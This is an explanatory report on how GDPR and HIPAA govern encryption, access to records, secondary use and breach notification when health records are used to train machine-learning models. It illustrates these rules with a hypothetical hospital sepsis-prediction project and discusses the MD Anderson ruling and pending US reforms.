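# GDPR and HIPAA requirements for encryption, access monitoring and secondary use of health data in machine-learning projects

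## The two laws and the route of a patient record into a model

Hospitals keep patient records to treat people and to get paid for it. These records (diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions, nurses' notes, scans) are also used to build machine-learning models that read X-rays, predict complications or summarise charts. Two laws govern most of this work. In the United States, it is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), with the regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued under it. In the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), it is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

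Both laws affect a training project at the same three points: how organisations protect records, chiefly by encryption; how they log and review who has opened them; and whether they may use them for training at all. The requirements differ, in large part because HIPAA applies based on who holds a record, while the GDPR applies based on the data itself. Both laws may also change. HHS proposed stricter HIPAA security rules in January 2025, and the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, under the title Digital Omnibus. Neither proposal is binding unless it is adopted.

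### Whom each law binds

HIPAA binds covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert health information from one format to another) and health care providers that send information electronically in connection with a transaction for which HHS has adopted a standard, such as an insurance claim. Practically every hospital qualifies, but a therapist who accepts only cash may not. A business associate is a contractor that handles protected health information (PHI) for a covered entity or for another business associate. PHI is, roughly, identifiable health information held by a covered entity or business associate. If a hospital hires an analytics company, and the company stores the records with a cloud provider, both the company and the cloud provider are business associates. Each of these relationships requires a written contract,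 and business associates also answer directly to HHS for some of the rules. HHS says that anyone else "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules".

The GDPR contains no such list of holders, so it applies to hospitals, start-ups and universities alike. It covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, and almost anything an organisation might do with it, from collection and storage to consultation, disclosure and erasure. It exempts what private individuals do in a purely personal or household capacity. Under Article 3, it applies to organisations with an establishment in the Union, wherever they process the data, and to outsiders who offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. A Munich company that trains on records from Texas is therefore covered, while a Texan company with no European business that trains on the same records is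 not. The two laws also treat the dead differently, which matters in a dataset of intensive-care patients. The GDPR protects only the living, though member states may legislate for the dead, while HIPAA protects a patient's records for 50 years after death.

A consumer health app shows how much these starting points differ. HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) describes a woman who uses an app to manage a chronic condition. She downloads her data from her doctor's record system through the patient portal and loads them into the app. The developer is not a business associate, because it works for her rather than for a provider. HIPAA therefore protects her test results on the doctor's server but not on the developer's. This would still be true if her doctor recommended the app or if she asked for a data-exchange arrangement. The developer would become a business associate if the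 provider contracted with it to monitor and counsel patients. HHS also considers a developer that offers one version of an app to a health plan's members and another to the general public. HIPAA covers only the plan's version, as long as the developer keeps the two sets of data separate.

HIPAA does not prevent that developer from training a model on the public version's data. Other American laws may, and HHS points developers to the Federal Trade Commission Act and the commission's Health Breach Notification Rule. If the developer offers the app to users in France, the GDPR applies, even if the company has no office in Europe and charges nothing. Glucose readings are health data, so training on them needs both a legal basis and an exception to the general ban on using such data. The household exemption applies to the user but does not cover the company.

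### The rules that matter for a training project

HIPAA works through three sets of regulations. The Privacy Rule determines when a covered entity or business associate may use or disclose PHI; it does not cover data that pass one of its two tests for de-identification. The Security Rule requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for electronic PHI (ePHI). Encryption is one of its "addressable" specifications, which an organisation may replace or decline for documented reasons. The Breach Notification Rule requires notice to patients and HHS, and in large cases to the media, after a breach of PHI that the holder had not properly secured.

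The GDPR is a single text of 99 articles, of which nine carry most of the weight here.

- Article 5 sets the principles, among them purpose limitation, data minimisation and security, and makes the responsible organisation prove that it follows them.
- Article 6 lists six legal bases, at least one of which every use of personal data needs.
- Article 9 forbids the use of health and genetic data, among other sensitive kinds, unless one of ten exceptions applies.
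- Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into a system from the design stage and to restrict access by default.
- Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and names encryption and pseudonymisation as possible measures.
- Article 33 allows 72 hours, where feasible, for reporting a breach to the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
- Article 34 requires notice to the people affected when the risk to them is likely to be high.
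- Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before high-risk processing, including large-scale use of health data.
- Article 89 sets safeguards for research and statistics, and permits national law to relax some individual rights for them.

### Enforcers and maximum penalties

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, enforces HIPAA's Privacy and Security Rules, according to CMS's *HIPAA Enforcement Statistics*. OCR also handles breach notification. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, oversees HIPAA's rules on billing formats and identifiers. State attorneys general can bring civil suits, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations.

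Civil penalties rise with culpability. The current amounts come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), the delayed adjustment for 2025, which took effect on 28 January 2026. There was no adjustment for 2026 because the government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price index, on which the statute relies. The White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies to keep the existing levels in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

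The regulation sets the same yearly penalty cap for all four tiers of culpability. HHS has since concluded that this was not the best reading of the statute. Its *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019) introduced lower caps for the three lesser tiers, which apply indefinitely.

| Culpability | Penalty per violation | Yearly cap in the regulation | Yearly cap under the 2019 notice, before inflation |
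|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and with reasonable diligence would not have known | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause, no wilful neglect | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in that time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

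If the lower caps have risen by the same factor as the top one, they are now about $36,500, $146,000 and $365,000. Each cap covers violations of the same requirement in one calendar year, so an organisation that breaks several requirements over several years faces a separate cap for each requirement in each year.

Few cases end in payment. HHS told Congress that OCR received 30,256 new complaints in 2024 and closed nine complaint investigations with settlements or penalties totaling $1,180,781. When OCR settles, HHS explains, it accepts a percentage of the penalty it could have imposed. A single penalty can still exceed the 2024 total. HHS lists one of $1.5 million against the eyewear retailer Warby Parker after a hacking investigation.

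In Europe each country has its own independent supervisory authority, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings them together. Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. For breaches of Articles 25 and 32 to 35, the maximum is €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Articles 5, 6 and 9, it is €20 million or 4%. The percentages exceed the fixed sums once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €5 billion faces up to €200 million under the higher maximum. A security failure can fall under either maximum, because Article 32 covers security and Article 5 lists it among the principles.

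Besides fining an organisation, an authority enforcing the GDPR can order it to limit or stop its processing, which could hurt a training project more than a fine would. Patients can also claim compensation in court under the GDPR, whereas HIPAA gives them no right to sue. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its authority may fine public bodies, so a public hospital may escape a fine for a failure that brings its private contractor a large one.

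### Primary use, secondary use and the roles of the parties

Primary use of a health record means using it to care for the person it describes. Secondary use means using it for any other purpose, such as research, planning or training a model. For example, a blood-pressure reading that a nurse checked during a patient's care is put to secondary use when an engineer adds it to a training set. HIPAA uses neither term and instead groups uses into categories such as treatment, payment, health care operations and research. The GDPR uses the term "further processing".

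A hospital group might give a company the records of 400,000 patients so that the company can train a model to predict sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so the group wants a warning some hours before the signs become obvious at the bedside. The group collected the records for care, so using them to train the model is secondary use, even though the aim is medical.

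If the hospitals are in Europe, the group is the controller, the party that decides why and how the data are used. The company is a processor if it trains the model on the group's documented instructions and for the group's purposes. The names used in the contract do not settle these roles. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that begins to determine purposes and means counts as a controller for that processing. If the company keeps the records to improve a product it sells to other hospitals, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exception. If the group and the company set the purposes and means together, they are joint controllers. They must then agree openly on who does what, and patients may exercise their rights against either.

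If the hospitals are American, the group is a covered entity and the company is its business associate, as long as it works on the group's behalf. These roles resemble the GDPR's controller and processor but are defined differently. Anybody can be a controller, while a covered entity has to be a provider, plan or clearinghouse. A company that receives the records for its own purposes is not acting as a business associate. The Privacy Rule must permit that disclosure, and once the group has lawfully made it, HIPAA may no longer apply to the records the company received.

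### From the record system to the bedside

The sepsis project begins with extraction. An analyst at the hospital group queries the electronic record system and saves vital signs with their times, laboratory values, antibiotic orders and free-text notes to files. This creates a second copy of the data outside the system that controls access to the original. The copy often still contains names or record numbers, because the analyst needs them to join tables. The group's data team can read it, and so can anyone else with rights to the export folder.

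The files then go to a staging area that the company's engineers can reach, often in a rented cloud. The engineers clean the tables, align the clocks of different machines and remove or replace identifiers, unless the group did so before handing the files over. The raw files, cleaned tables, temporary files and backups may all exist at the same time. Engineers on both sides can read them, and the cloud provider's administrators may be able to as well, depending on who holds the encryption keys. Article 29 of the GDPR bars people who work for the controller or the processor from using the data except on the controller's instructions, even if they are able to open the files.

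The model also needs labels showing which patients developed sepsis and when. Billing codes indicate this only roughly, so clinicians or hired annotators review a sample of the charts and mark the hour of onset. Labelling puts another copy of those charts into an annotation tool, and people read the records more closely at this stage than at any other. They see whole notes, which may still contain a daughter's name or a patient's employer after software has removed the obvious identifiers.

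Few people need to look at the data during training. Software loads the labelled data into processor memory and leaves cached copies on local disks, which anyone with an account on the computing cluster may be able to open. The program also periodically saves a checkpoint, a file of the model's parameters, so that a crashed run can resume. These parameters are numbers derived from the patients' records. Whether they still contain personal data is disputed, and the answer has large consequences. Engineers tend to treat checkpoints as software and copy them to shared repositories, where colleagues who never had access to the records can download them.

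The team evaluates the model on patients kept out of training, which means 80,000 people if the team holds back a fifth. Evaluation produces new information about individuals, namely a risk score for each patient and lists of the cases the model missed. Data scientists and clinicians then open individual charts to find out why the model missed those cases, and some of these charts end up in slides and bug reports.

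Once deployed, the model runs on the live records of current hospital patients. Treating staff see the alerts, and the company's support engineers may see the logs of inputs and scores used to check whether accuracy is falling. Using an alert to send a nurse to a patient is primary use. If the company keeps the logs to train the next version, that is a new secondary use, involving patients who were not among the original 400,000.

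When a processor's work ends, GDPR Article 28 requires it to return or delete the data, as the controller chooses, and to delete existing copies unless the law requires storage. The processor can do this only if someone has kept track of the caches, backups and bug reports that contain the data.

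## When health data must be encrypted

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read them. HIPAA and the GDPR both require organisations to assess the risk to health records and encrypt where the assessment shows a need, but neither requires encryption for every record. For a project like the sepsis model, which puts the records of 400,000 patients in a rented cloud, an honest assessment under either law will nearly always favour encryption. It is less obvious which of the project's many copies of the data need it. Encryption also achieves little if too many people can use the keys.

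### HIPAA's addressable specifications

The Security Rule covers encryption in two places, both in *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* of the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. For stored data, § 164.312(a)(2)(iv) calls for covered entities and business associates to implement "a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" ePHI. For data crossing a network, § 164.312(e)(2)(ii) calls for them to implement a mechanism to encrypt ePHI "whenever deemed appropriate". Both specifications are labelled "Addressable". Some neighbouring specifications, such as giving every user a unique name or number, are labelled "Required" and must be implemented.

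HHS originally proposed requiring organisations to use some form of encryption on open networks such as the internet or dial-up lines, according to the rulemaking text that the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces in *HIPAA Security Regulations*. The final rule of 2003 made encryption addressable instead, and it still is.

An addressable specification obliges an organisation to go through a decision, which the eCFR's *§ 164.306 Security standards* lays out in paragraph (d):

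1. Assess whether encryption is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in the organisation's own environment, considering how much it is likely to protect ePHI.
2. If it is, implement it.
3. If it is not, document why.
4. In that case, also implement an equivalent alternative measure, if one is reasonable and appropriate.

In *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?*, HHS answers "No" and explains that an organisation may omit both encryption and any substitute for it if it can meet the underlying standard some other way and documents its reasons. For stored data, that standard is access control, which means that only people and programs with access rights may reach the ePHI. For data in transit, it is protection against unauthorised access on the network.

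Section 164.306 also lists what an organisation must weigh when it chooses security measures: its size, complexity and capabilities; its technical infrastructure; the cost of the measures; and the probability and criticality of the risks to ePHI. An organisation therefore cannot base its choice on cost alone.

The decision depends on a risk analysis, which is a required specification in § 164.308 of the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*. The organisation must accurately and thoroughly assess the risks and vulnerabilities to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the ePHI it holds. The rule prescribes no format, but a usable analysis lists where ePHI is, what could happen to it in each place, how likely that is, how much harm would follow and which safeguards already exist. A second required specification is to reduce the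 risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. If the analysis covers the hospital's record system but omits the folder to which an analyst exported 400,000 records, the organisation has not made a valid decision about encrypting that folder.

Encryption is clearly reasonable for the sepsis project's staging area. The hospital group is large, cloud providers offer disk encryption as a standard setting, the extra cost is small and a leak would expose a great many people. An old bedside monitor that feeds vital signs into the record system may run software that cannot encrypt anything. In that case, the hospital can document the limitation and put its monitors on a separate network that outsiders cannot reach. It must also review its security measures as needed to keep the protection reasonable and appropriate, so the documented limitation no longer justifies leaving the data unencrypted once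 the hospital buys monitors that can encrypt it.

### Article 32 of the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to match their security measures to the risk. These measures include, "as appropriate", encryption and pseudonymisation; the ability to keep systems confidential, intact, available and resilient; the ability to restore data promptly after an incident; and regular testing of the measures.

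The assessment starts with harm to the people whose data is processed. The organisation considers how the data might be destroyed, lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation, whether by accident or by attack. It estimates how likely each event is and how severely it would affect patients, given the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. For example, a patient may lose her job if her employer learns of her HIV diagnosis, even if the hospital loses nothing. The organisation then chooses protective measures that reduce the risk to an appropriate level, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of implementation.

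The duty grows as technology improves because the law refers to the "state of the art". Disk encryption, once a specialist product, now comes with ordinary laptops and cloud accounts, so organisations can rarely argue that it costs too much. An encryption method that was sound in 2016 may also be too weak today, and an organisation that still relies on it cannot defend itself by saying that the data are technically encrypted.

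Article 32 does not label any measure "addressable", as HIPAA does, or set a procedure for declining one. Article 5 requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, so a European hospital that leaves patient records unencrypted must be able to show that its security was still appropriate, which would be very difficult for health data on this scale. Unlike HIPAA, Article 32 does not treat an organisation's size as a separate factor, but a small clinic can still argue that a measure costs too much for the risk it removes. National law may be stricter, because Article 9 allows member states to add conditions for the use of health and genetic data.

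The GDPR and HIPAA assessments share much of their content, so a group working in both Europe and the United States can do most of the work once. The GDPR assessment must explicitly describe the harm to patients, which the project's Article 35 impact assessment has to contain anyway, and the HIPAA assessment must include a documented decision on each addressable specification.

### The MD Anderson ruling

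In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), a federal appeals court considered how much HIPAA's encryption specification requires of an organisation that has decided to encrypt. Judge Oldham, writing for a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, described three losses of unencrypted devices at the Houston centre. In 2012 somebody stole a faculty member's laptop, which had no password and held ePHI on 29,021 people. The same year a trainee lost a USB drive on her way home, with data on more than 2,000 people. In 2013 a visiting researcher mislaid another, with data on nearly 3,600.

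The centre reported the losses, and HHS fined it $4,348,000: $1,348,000 for violating the encryption specification and $1.5 million for each of two years of unlawful disclosure. The centre lost two levels of administrative appeal. After it went to court, HHS conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000. In January 2021 the court vacated the whole penalty for four independent reasons and sent the matter back to HHS.

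The first concerned the words "a mechanism". The centre's policy required staff to encrypt confidential data on portable devices, and it gave them a tool for this, called an IronKey, and trained them to use it. It also encrypted emails and some files in its clinical software. HHS argued that the three devices were nonetheless not encrypted at all. The court replied that this showed only that three people had ignored the mechanism, or that the centre had not enforced it rigorously enough. It added that, on HHS's reading, an organisation would break the rule even if all but three of its million USB drives were well encrypted and those three had left the factory unencrypted by accident. As Oldham pointed out, the regulation does not specify how effective a mechanism must be or how universally an organisation must enforce it.

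The court's second reason was that HHS had not proved a disclosure. HHS's regulation defines disclosure as releasing, transferring, providing access to or divulging information outside the organisation. The court read these verbs as describing something the organisation does, so having data stolen does not count. It also held that HHS had to prove that someone outside had received the data, which HHS conceded it could not do. An organisation can still disclose data without knowing it, for example by emailing a file to the wrong person.

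The court also found that HHS had treated similar cases differently. HHS had imposed no penalty on Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, after an employee's unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients was stolen in a burglary. Finally, the Fifth Circuit held that HHS had applied the wrong yearly cap. HHS had found "reasonable cause" rather than wilful neglect, and for that tier the statute limits penalties to $100,000 a year for violations of the same requirement. HHS had used a cap of $1.5 million, and its 2019 notice had treated the lower cap as a matter of discretion. Under the lower cap, penalties for three years of encryption violations and two years of disclosure violations could have totalled at most $500,000.

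The ruling considerably weakens the specification. On the court's reading, a hospital group that adopts an encryption policy, supplies the tools and trains its staff has an encryption mechanism, even if a data scientist then copies the training set to an unprotected laptop. Oldham accepted that the centre might have needed a better mechanism, and wrote that HHS could propose a stricter rule if it wanted to regulate how much effort organisations make.

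Much of the duty to encrypt survives the ruling, however. The centre had decided that encryption was reasonable and appropriate, so the court did not consider addressability. The ruling therefore does not protect an organisation that has no encryption mechanism and no documented reason for lacking one. Nor did the court address the separate duties to analyse and reduce risks, because the penalty did not rest on them. A hospital that knows its researchers carry unencrypted drives and does nothing could still be in breach of those duties. OCR's recent cases still focus on basics such as risk analysis and responding to known vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). The decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Encryption also still determines whether a hospital must notify patients after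 losing a device.

European law, by contrast, requires the controller to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this in December 2023, in a compensation case that followed a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It also held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, which resembles the Fifth Circuit's point about the million drives. A policy that researchers routinely ignored would be weak evidence that the controller's measures were appropriate.

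### The proposal to make encryption mandatory

HHS published a proposed replacement for these rules, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), on 6 January 2025. The reasons HHS gives include breaches and cyberattacks, deficiencies that OCR kept finding in investigations, and court decisions that affect enforcement.

The proposal would abolish the distinction between required and addressable specifications. Organisations would have to encrypt all ePHI at rest and in transit, using encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards". The proposed text would also define "implement" as putting a safeguard into effect throughout the enterprise. Under that definition, a policy and a box of encrypted drives would no longer be enough. There would be exceptions for four situations:

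- A system cannot support adequate encryption, and the organisation has a written plan to move the data to one that can.
- A patient who asks for her own records wants them unencrypted, after the organisation has told her of the risks.
- An emergency makes encryption infeasible, and the organisation uses other controls in the meantime.
- A medical device is too old to come under the current federal cybersecurity requirements for devices, or its manufacturer has stopped supporting it, and the hospital has installed the available updates.

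The old bedside monitor might qualify under the last of these, but the staging area, computing cluster and engineers' laptops would not, because modern systems of these kinds can all encrypt data.

Lawyers and industry groups objected to the proposal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that it might go too far by requiring encryption in almost all cases, and noted that organisations would have only 240 days to comply after a final rule was published. Clark Hill reports that HHS received more than 4,000 comments. Many supported stronger security, while others warned of the cost, especially for small and rural providers.

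The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal neither defines "prevailing cryptographic standards" nor names a source for them. It argues that organisations would have to guess what compliance means and that enforcement would be uneven. The association understands that OCR chose this wording to keep the Security Rule technology-neutral, so that it stays relevant and enforceable as technology changes. But HHS already names particular publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its guidance on breaches, so the association argues that neutrality need not prevent HHS from naming them here.

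The association is right that a named standard would make compliance easier to check. It would prefer the rule to cite guidance from a health-sector cybersecurity programme established under a 2015 statute, but it acknowledges that the programme has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main documents in 2023. The drawback is that a rule tied to those documents would become outdated as they do. NIST's catalogue of cryptographic standards, which the association also suggests, seems the better candidate.

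HHS has not issued a final rule, so the existing rule still applies. Vendors of compliance products often wrongly describe the proposal as final. In 2026, HHS moved the planned date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and changed the proposal's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. According to Clark Hill, that label generally means that an agency expects no final rule within 12 months, and HHS has given no reason for the change. Both firms stress that the date is an estimate. Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. If a final rule did appear in July 2027 and kept the 240-day period, organisations would have until about March 2028 to comply.

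### The Senate's cybersecurity bill

Congress could require encryption before HHS decides. The Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act (S.3315), sponsored by Senator Bill Cassidy, would order HHS to add an encryption requirement to the Security Rule. A Senate committee approved the bill 22 to 1 in February 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform*. The U.S. Senate's official print of the *Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act of 2025* (2026) shows that Cassidy reported it to the full chamber on 23 March.

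Congress.gov, the legislature's public database, listed the bill for the Senate floor on 30 September (*Senate Floor Today*, Newsroom America, 2026). The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that week, according to Greig's *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*, published on 7 October 2026. House leaders of both parties did not respond to Greig's questions about the bill. It will lapse unless the House also passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

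Cassidy submitted a complete replacement text on 9 June, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. Greig's summary of the bill that passed is consistent with this text, though the Senate may have changed details before the vote. Section 8 would require covered entities, business associates and other private organisations in the health sector to adopt minimum security practices, including multifactor authentication, monitoring with penetration tests, and "encryption of protected health information, or a successor technology". The section lists no exceptions and does not distinguish stored data from data in transit, so HHS would have to settle both points. The practices would have to be based on national frameworks, with several from NIST given as examples, which partly addresses the EHR Association's complaint.

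The new requirements would take effect 36 months after enactment. Even if the president signed the bill in December 2026, organisations would not have to comply until December 2029, well after the date HHS's timetable implies.

### Encryption and keys in the sepsis project

Under current law, the hospital group and the company have to decide whether to encrypt each copy of the data. Disk encryption alone leaves several gaps in protection.

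| Copy of the data | Suitable encryption | Who can still read it |
|---|---|---|
| Disks in the staging area | Encryption of the whole disk | Any account with rights to the files while the system is running |
| Network traffic | Encrypted connections, both into the cloud and inside it | The programs at each end |
| Backups | A separate key for backups | Anyone who can restore a backup |
| Notebooks | Encrypted laptops and an encrypted private code repository | Everyone with access to the repository |
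| Caches | A disk key that the machine discards when it shuts down | Other accounts on the same machine, if permissions are loose |
| Embeddings | The same protection as the notes they come from | Everyone who can query the database |
| Checkpoints | The same protection as the training data | Everyone who can load the model |

Disk encryption protects data on stolen hardware. It would have protected the patients whose data was on the laptop stolen in Houston, provided the thief could not log in. Once a machine has started and unlocked the disk, the operating system decrypts files for any account that has permission to open them. Disk encryption therefore does not stop an attacker who has taken over such an account, or an engineer who uses her own account to open files she has no reason to see.

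Teams easily overlook traffic inside the cluster, where training data travel from storage to the processors and machines sharing a large job exchange results. HHS's original proposal concerned open networks, but the rule in force covers ePHI sent over "an electronic communications network", without that limit. A team may conclude that encryption between two machines in the same locked room is unnecessary, but it needs to make and document that decision.

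Data scientists often keep code and its output together in files called notebooks. If an engineer prints ten rows of a patient table to check a date format, those patients' data stay in the notebook when she saves it. Encrypting her laptop protects the copy stored there, but not the copy she uploads to the team's code repository, where colleagues can read it.

Embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such as a nurse's note, so that software can find similar texts. If the database stores an embedding next to a patient's record number, the embedding is information about that patient, even though a person can't read it, and the encryption rules apply to it as they do to the note. Checkpoints may or may not count as personal data, but encrypting them takes little effort, so the group can do it before that question is settled.

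Cloud systems usually encrypt each file or disk with its own data key, then encrypt the data keys with a master key kept in a dedicated key service. Whoever controls the master key controls access to all the data encrypted under it. If the cloud provider creates and manages that key, encryption protects the data if disks are stolen, but the group has to trust the provider's internal controls. If the group manages the key within the provider's service, it can decide which accounts may use the key, see when they use it and withdraw permission. Keeping the master key on its own premises gives the group the most control, but training stops whenever the connection to the key fails.

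Neither law specifies who must hold the keys. But HIPAA's encryption specification for stored data is part of its access-control standard, and a key that the whole engineering team can use does little to restrict access. In the sepsis project, the group could hold the master key and let only the company's training job use it during the contract. When the work ends, the group withdraws permission and destroys the key, which makes every file and backup encrypted under it unreadable. This helps meet the GDPR's requirement that a processor return or delete the data, but it does not affect copies that the company saved elsewhere unencrypted or under a different key.

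Losing an encryption key makes the data unreadable, just as destroying the key would. GDPR and HIPAA both protect the availability of data as well as their confidentiality, so the group needs a secure spare copy of any key that protects records it cannot replace.

Some steps require readable data. Annotators must be able to read a chart to mark the hour of onset. Ordinary training software computes with actual values, such as a heart rate of 118, so the machine decrypts each batch of records and holds it in memory during processing. During that time, an administrator with full control of the machine could copy the data. Special processors and cryptographic methods can reduce this exposure, but they slow processing somewhat. Without them, the group has to limit who can log in to the training machines and what those people can copy off them.

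## What encryption changes after a data breach

Under both GDPR and HIPAA, encryption can reduce an organization's duties after a data breach, even where the law did not require the data to be encrypted. A hospital that loses encrypted records may not have to tell patients, and under HIPAA it may not have to tell anyone. If the records were unencrypted, it may have to notify the affected patients, alert the press and answer an investigator's questions. Encryption reduces these duties only if the data were encrypted at the time of the breach and the intruder did not also get the key.

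### Secured and unsecured PHI

HIPAA requires notification only for breaches of "unsecured" PHI. The eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines this as PHI that the holder has not made unusable, unreadable or indecipherable to unauthorised people by a method HHS has specified. The 2009 HITECH Act gave HHS 60 days to specify such methods, as HHS noted when it published the first list.

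HHS accepts two methods, encryption and destruction. Encryption must leave "a low probability of assigning meaning" to the data without a key or other confidential process. It counts only if nobody has breached that key or process, so HHS advises organisations to keep keys on a separate device or in a separate place from the data. HHS names these NIST publications as benchmarks:

- **Stored data:** Special Publication 800-111, on encrypting storage in end-user devices such as laptops.
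- **Data crossing a network:** 800-52 on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and 800-77 and 800-113 on two kinds of virtual private network. Other methods qualify if they have passed validation under FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for cryptographic products.
- **Discarded disks and drives:** 800-88, on erasing or destroying media so that nobody can retrieve the data.

Paper charts count as destroyed only after shredding or something equally thorough. Blacking out the names is not enough.

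HHS last reviewed the list in July 2013, and NIST has since replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3. For stored data, HHS names only NIST's guide to encryption on end-user devices, SP 800-111. It says in a footnote that it will consider NIST's guidelines for large storage systems once they exist. The sepsis project keeps most of its data in such systems, but the hospital group can still follow the principles of 800-111 there, using a NIST-approved algorithm and storing the keys elsewhere. It should also keep records of these settings, because after a theft it may need to prove that the data were encrypted.

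### The four-factor test

If the PHI was unsecured, the organisation has to work out whether a breach occurred. The eCFR defines a breach as any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. It excludes three kinds of mistake:

- An employee opens the wrong file in good faith while doing her job, and no improper use follows.
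- Someone with authorised access accidentally sends PHI to another authorised person in the same organisation, and no improper use follows.
- The organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not have retained the information.

In all other cases the law presumes a breach. An organisation can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that anyone has compromised the PHI. Its risk assessment must cover at least four factors:

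1. The nature and extent of the PHI, including the types of identifiers and how easily someone could re-identify the patients. A table of heart rates without names is less revealing than a psychiatrist's notes.
2. Who used or received the PHI. A doctor at another hospital has professional duties of confidentiality, while a criminal has none.
3. Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it. Logs may show that nobody opened a folder during the hour it was exposed.
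4. How far the organisation has reduced the risk, for example by obtaining reliable assurance that a recipient deleted the file.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "low". It places the burden of proof on the organisation, which must show either that it sent every required notice or that no breach occurred. In the MD Anderson penalty case, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit required HHS to prove that an outsider had received the data. A hospital with no logs will struggle to show that nobody viewed a file. It can instead skip the assessment and notify everyone affected.

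### HIPAA's deadlines

| Who must be told | Which breaches of unsecured PHI | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected patient | All | 60 calendar days after discovery |
| Prominent local media | More than 500 residents of one state or jurisdiction affected | 60 calendar days after discovery |
| HHS | 500 or more people affected | At the same time as the patients |
| HHS | Fewer than 500 people affected | 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery |
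| The covered entity, by its business associate | All | 60 calendar days after the business associate's discovery |

HIPAA requires organisations to notify patients, media and covered entities "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 days after discovering a breach, so a hospital that has all the facts after ten days should not wait another fifty. An organisation must postpone notices if a law enforcement official states that they would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security. If the statement is only oral, the delay can last no more than 30 days.

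A breach counts as discovered on the first day that any employee or agent, other than the culprit, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the sepsis company is legally the hospital group's agent, the group's 60-day notification period starts when the company discovers the breach. If the company is an independent contractor, the period normally starts when it reports the breach to the group. Patients could then go uninformed for 120 days, because the company and the group each have up to 60 days to give notice, so the group should set a much shorter reporting deadline in the contract.

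Notices normally go by first-class post, or by email to patients who have agreed to it. They must explain in plain language what happened, what kinds of information were involved, what patients can do to protect themselves and what the organisation is doing about the breach. In a dataset of 400,000 people, many addresses will be out of date. If the organisation lacks usable contact details for ten or more patients, it must post a notice on its home page for 90 days or use major media in the areas where those patients probably live. It must also run a toll-free number for at least 90 days. HHS publishes a list of breaches affecting 500 or more people, and OCR investigates each of them.

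### Notification under the GDPR

The GDPR defines a personal data breach more broadly, as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Encrypted data are not excluded, so the loss of an encrypted laptop is still a breach. The controller's duties depend on the risk to the people concerned:

- **Risk unlikely:** The controller documents the breach, its effects and its own response, but does not have to notify anyone.
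- **Risk not unlikely:** Under Article 33, the controller also notifies the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.
- **High risk likely:** Under Article 34, the controller also tells the patients without undue delay.

A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must explain why. It rarely has all the details of the breach by then, so Article 33 lets it send the authority information in stages. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay after it becomes aware of a breach.

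Article 34(3)(a) exempts a controller from telling patients about a breach if it had applied measures, such as encryption, that make the data unintelligible to unauthorised people. Article 33, which requires the controller to notify the authority, has no matching exemption. Encryption removes that duty only if it makes any risk to patients unlikely, which it sometimes cannot do.

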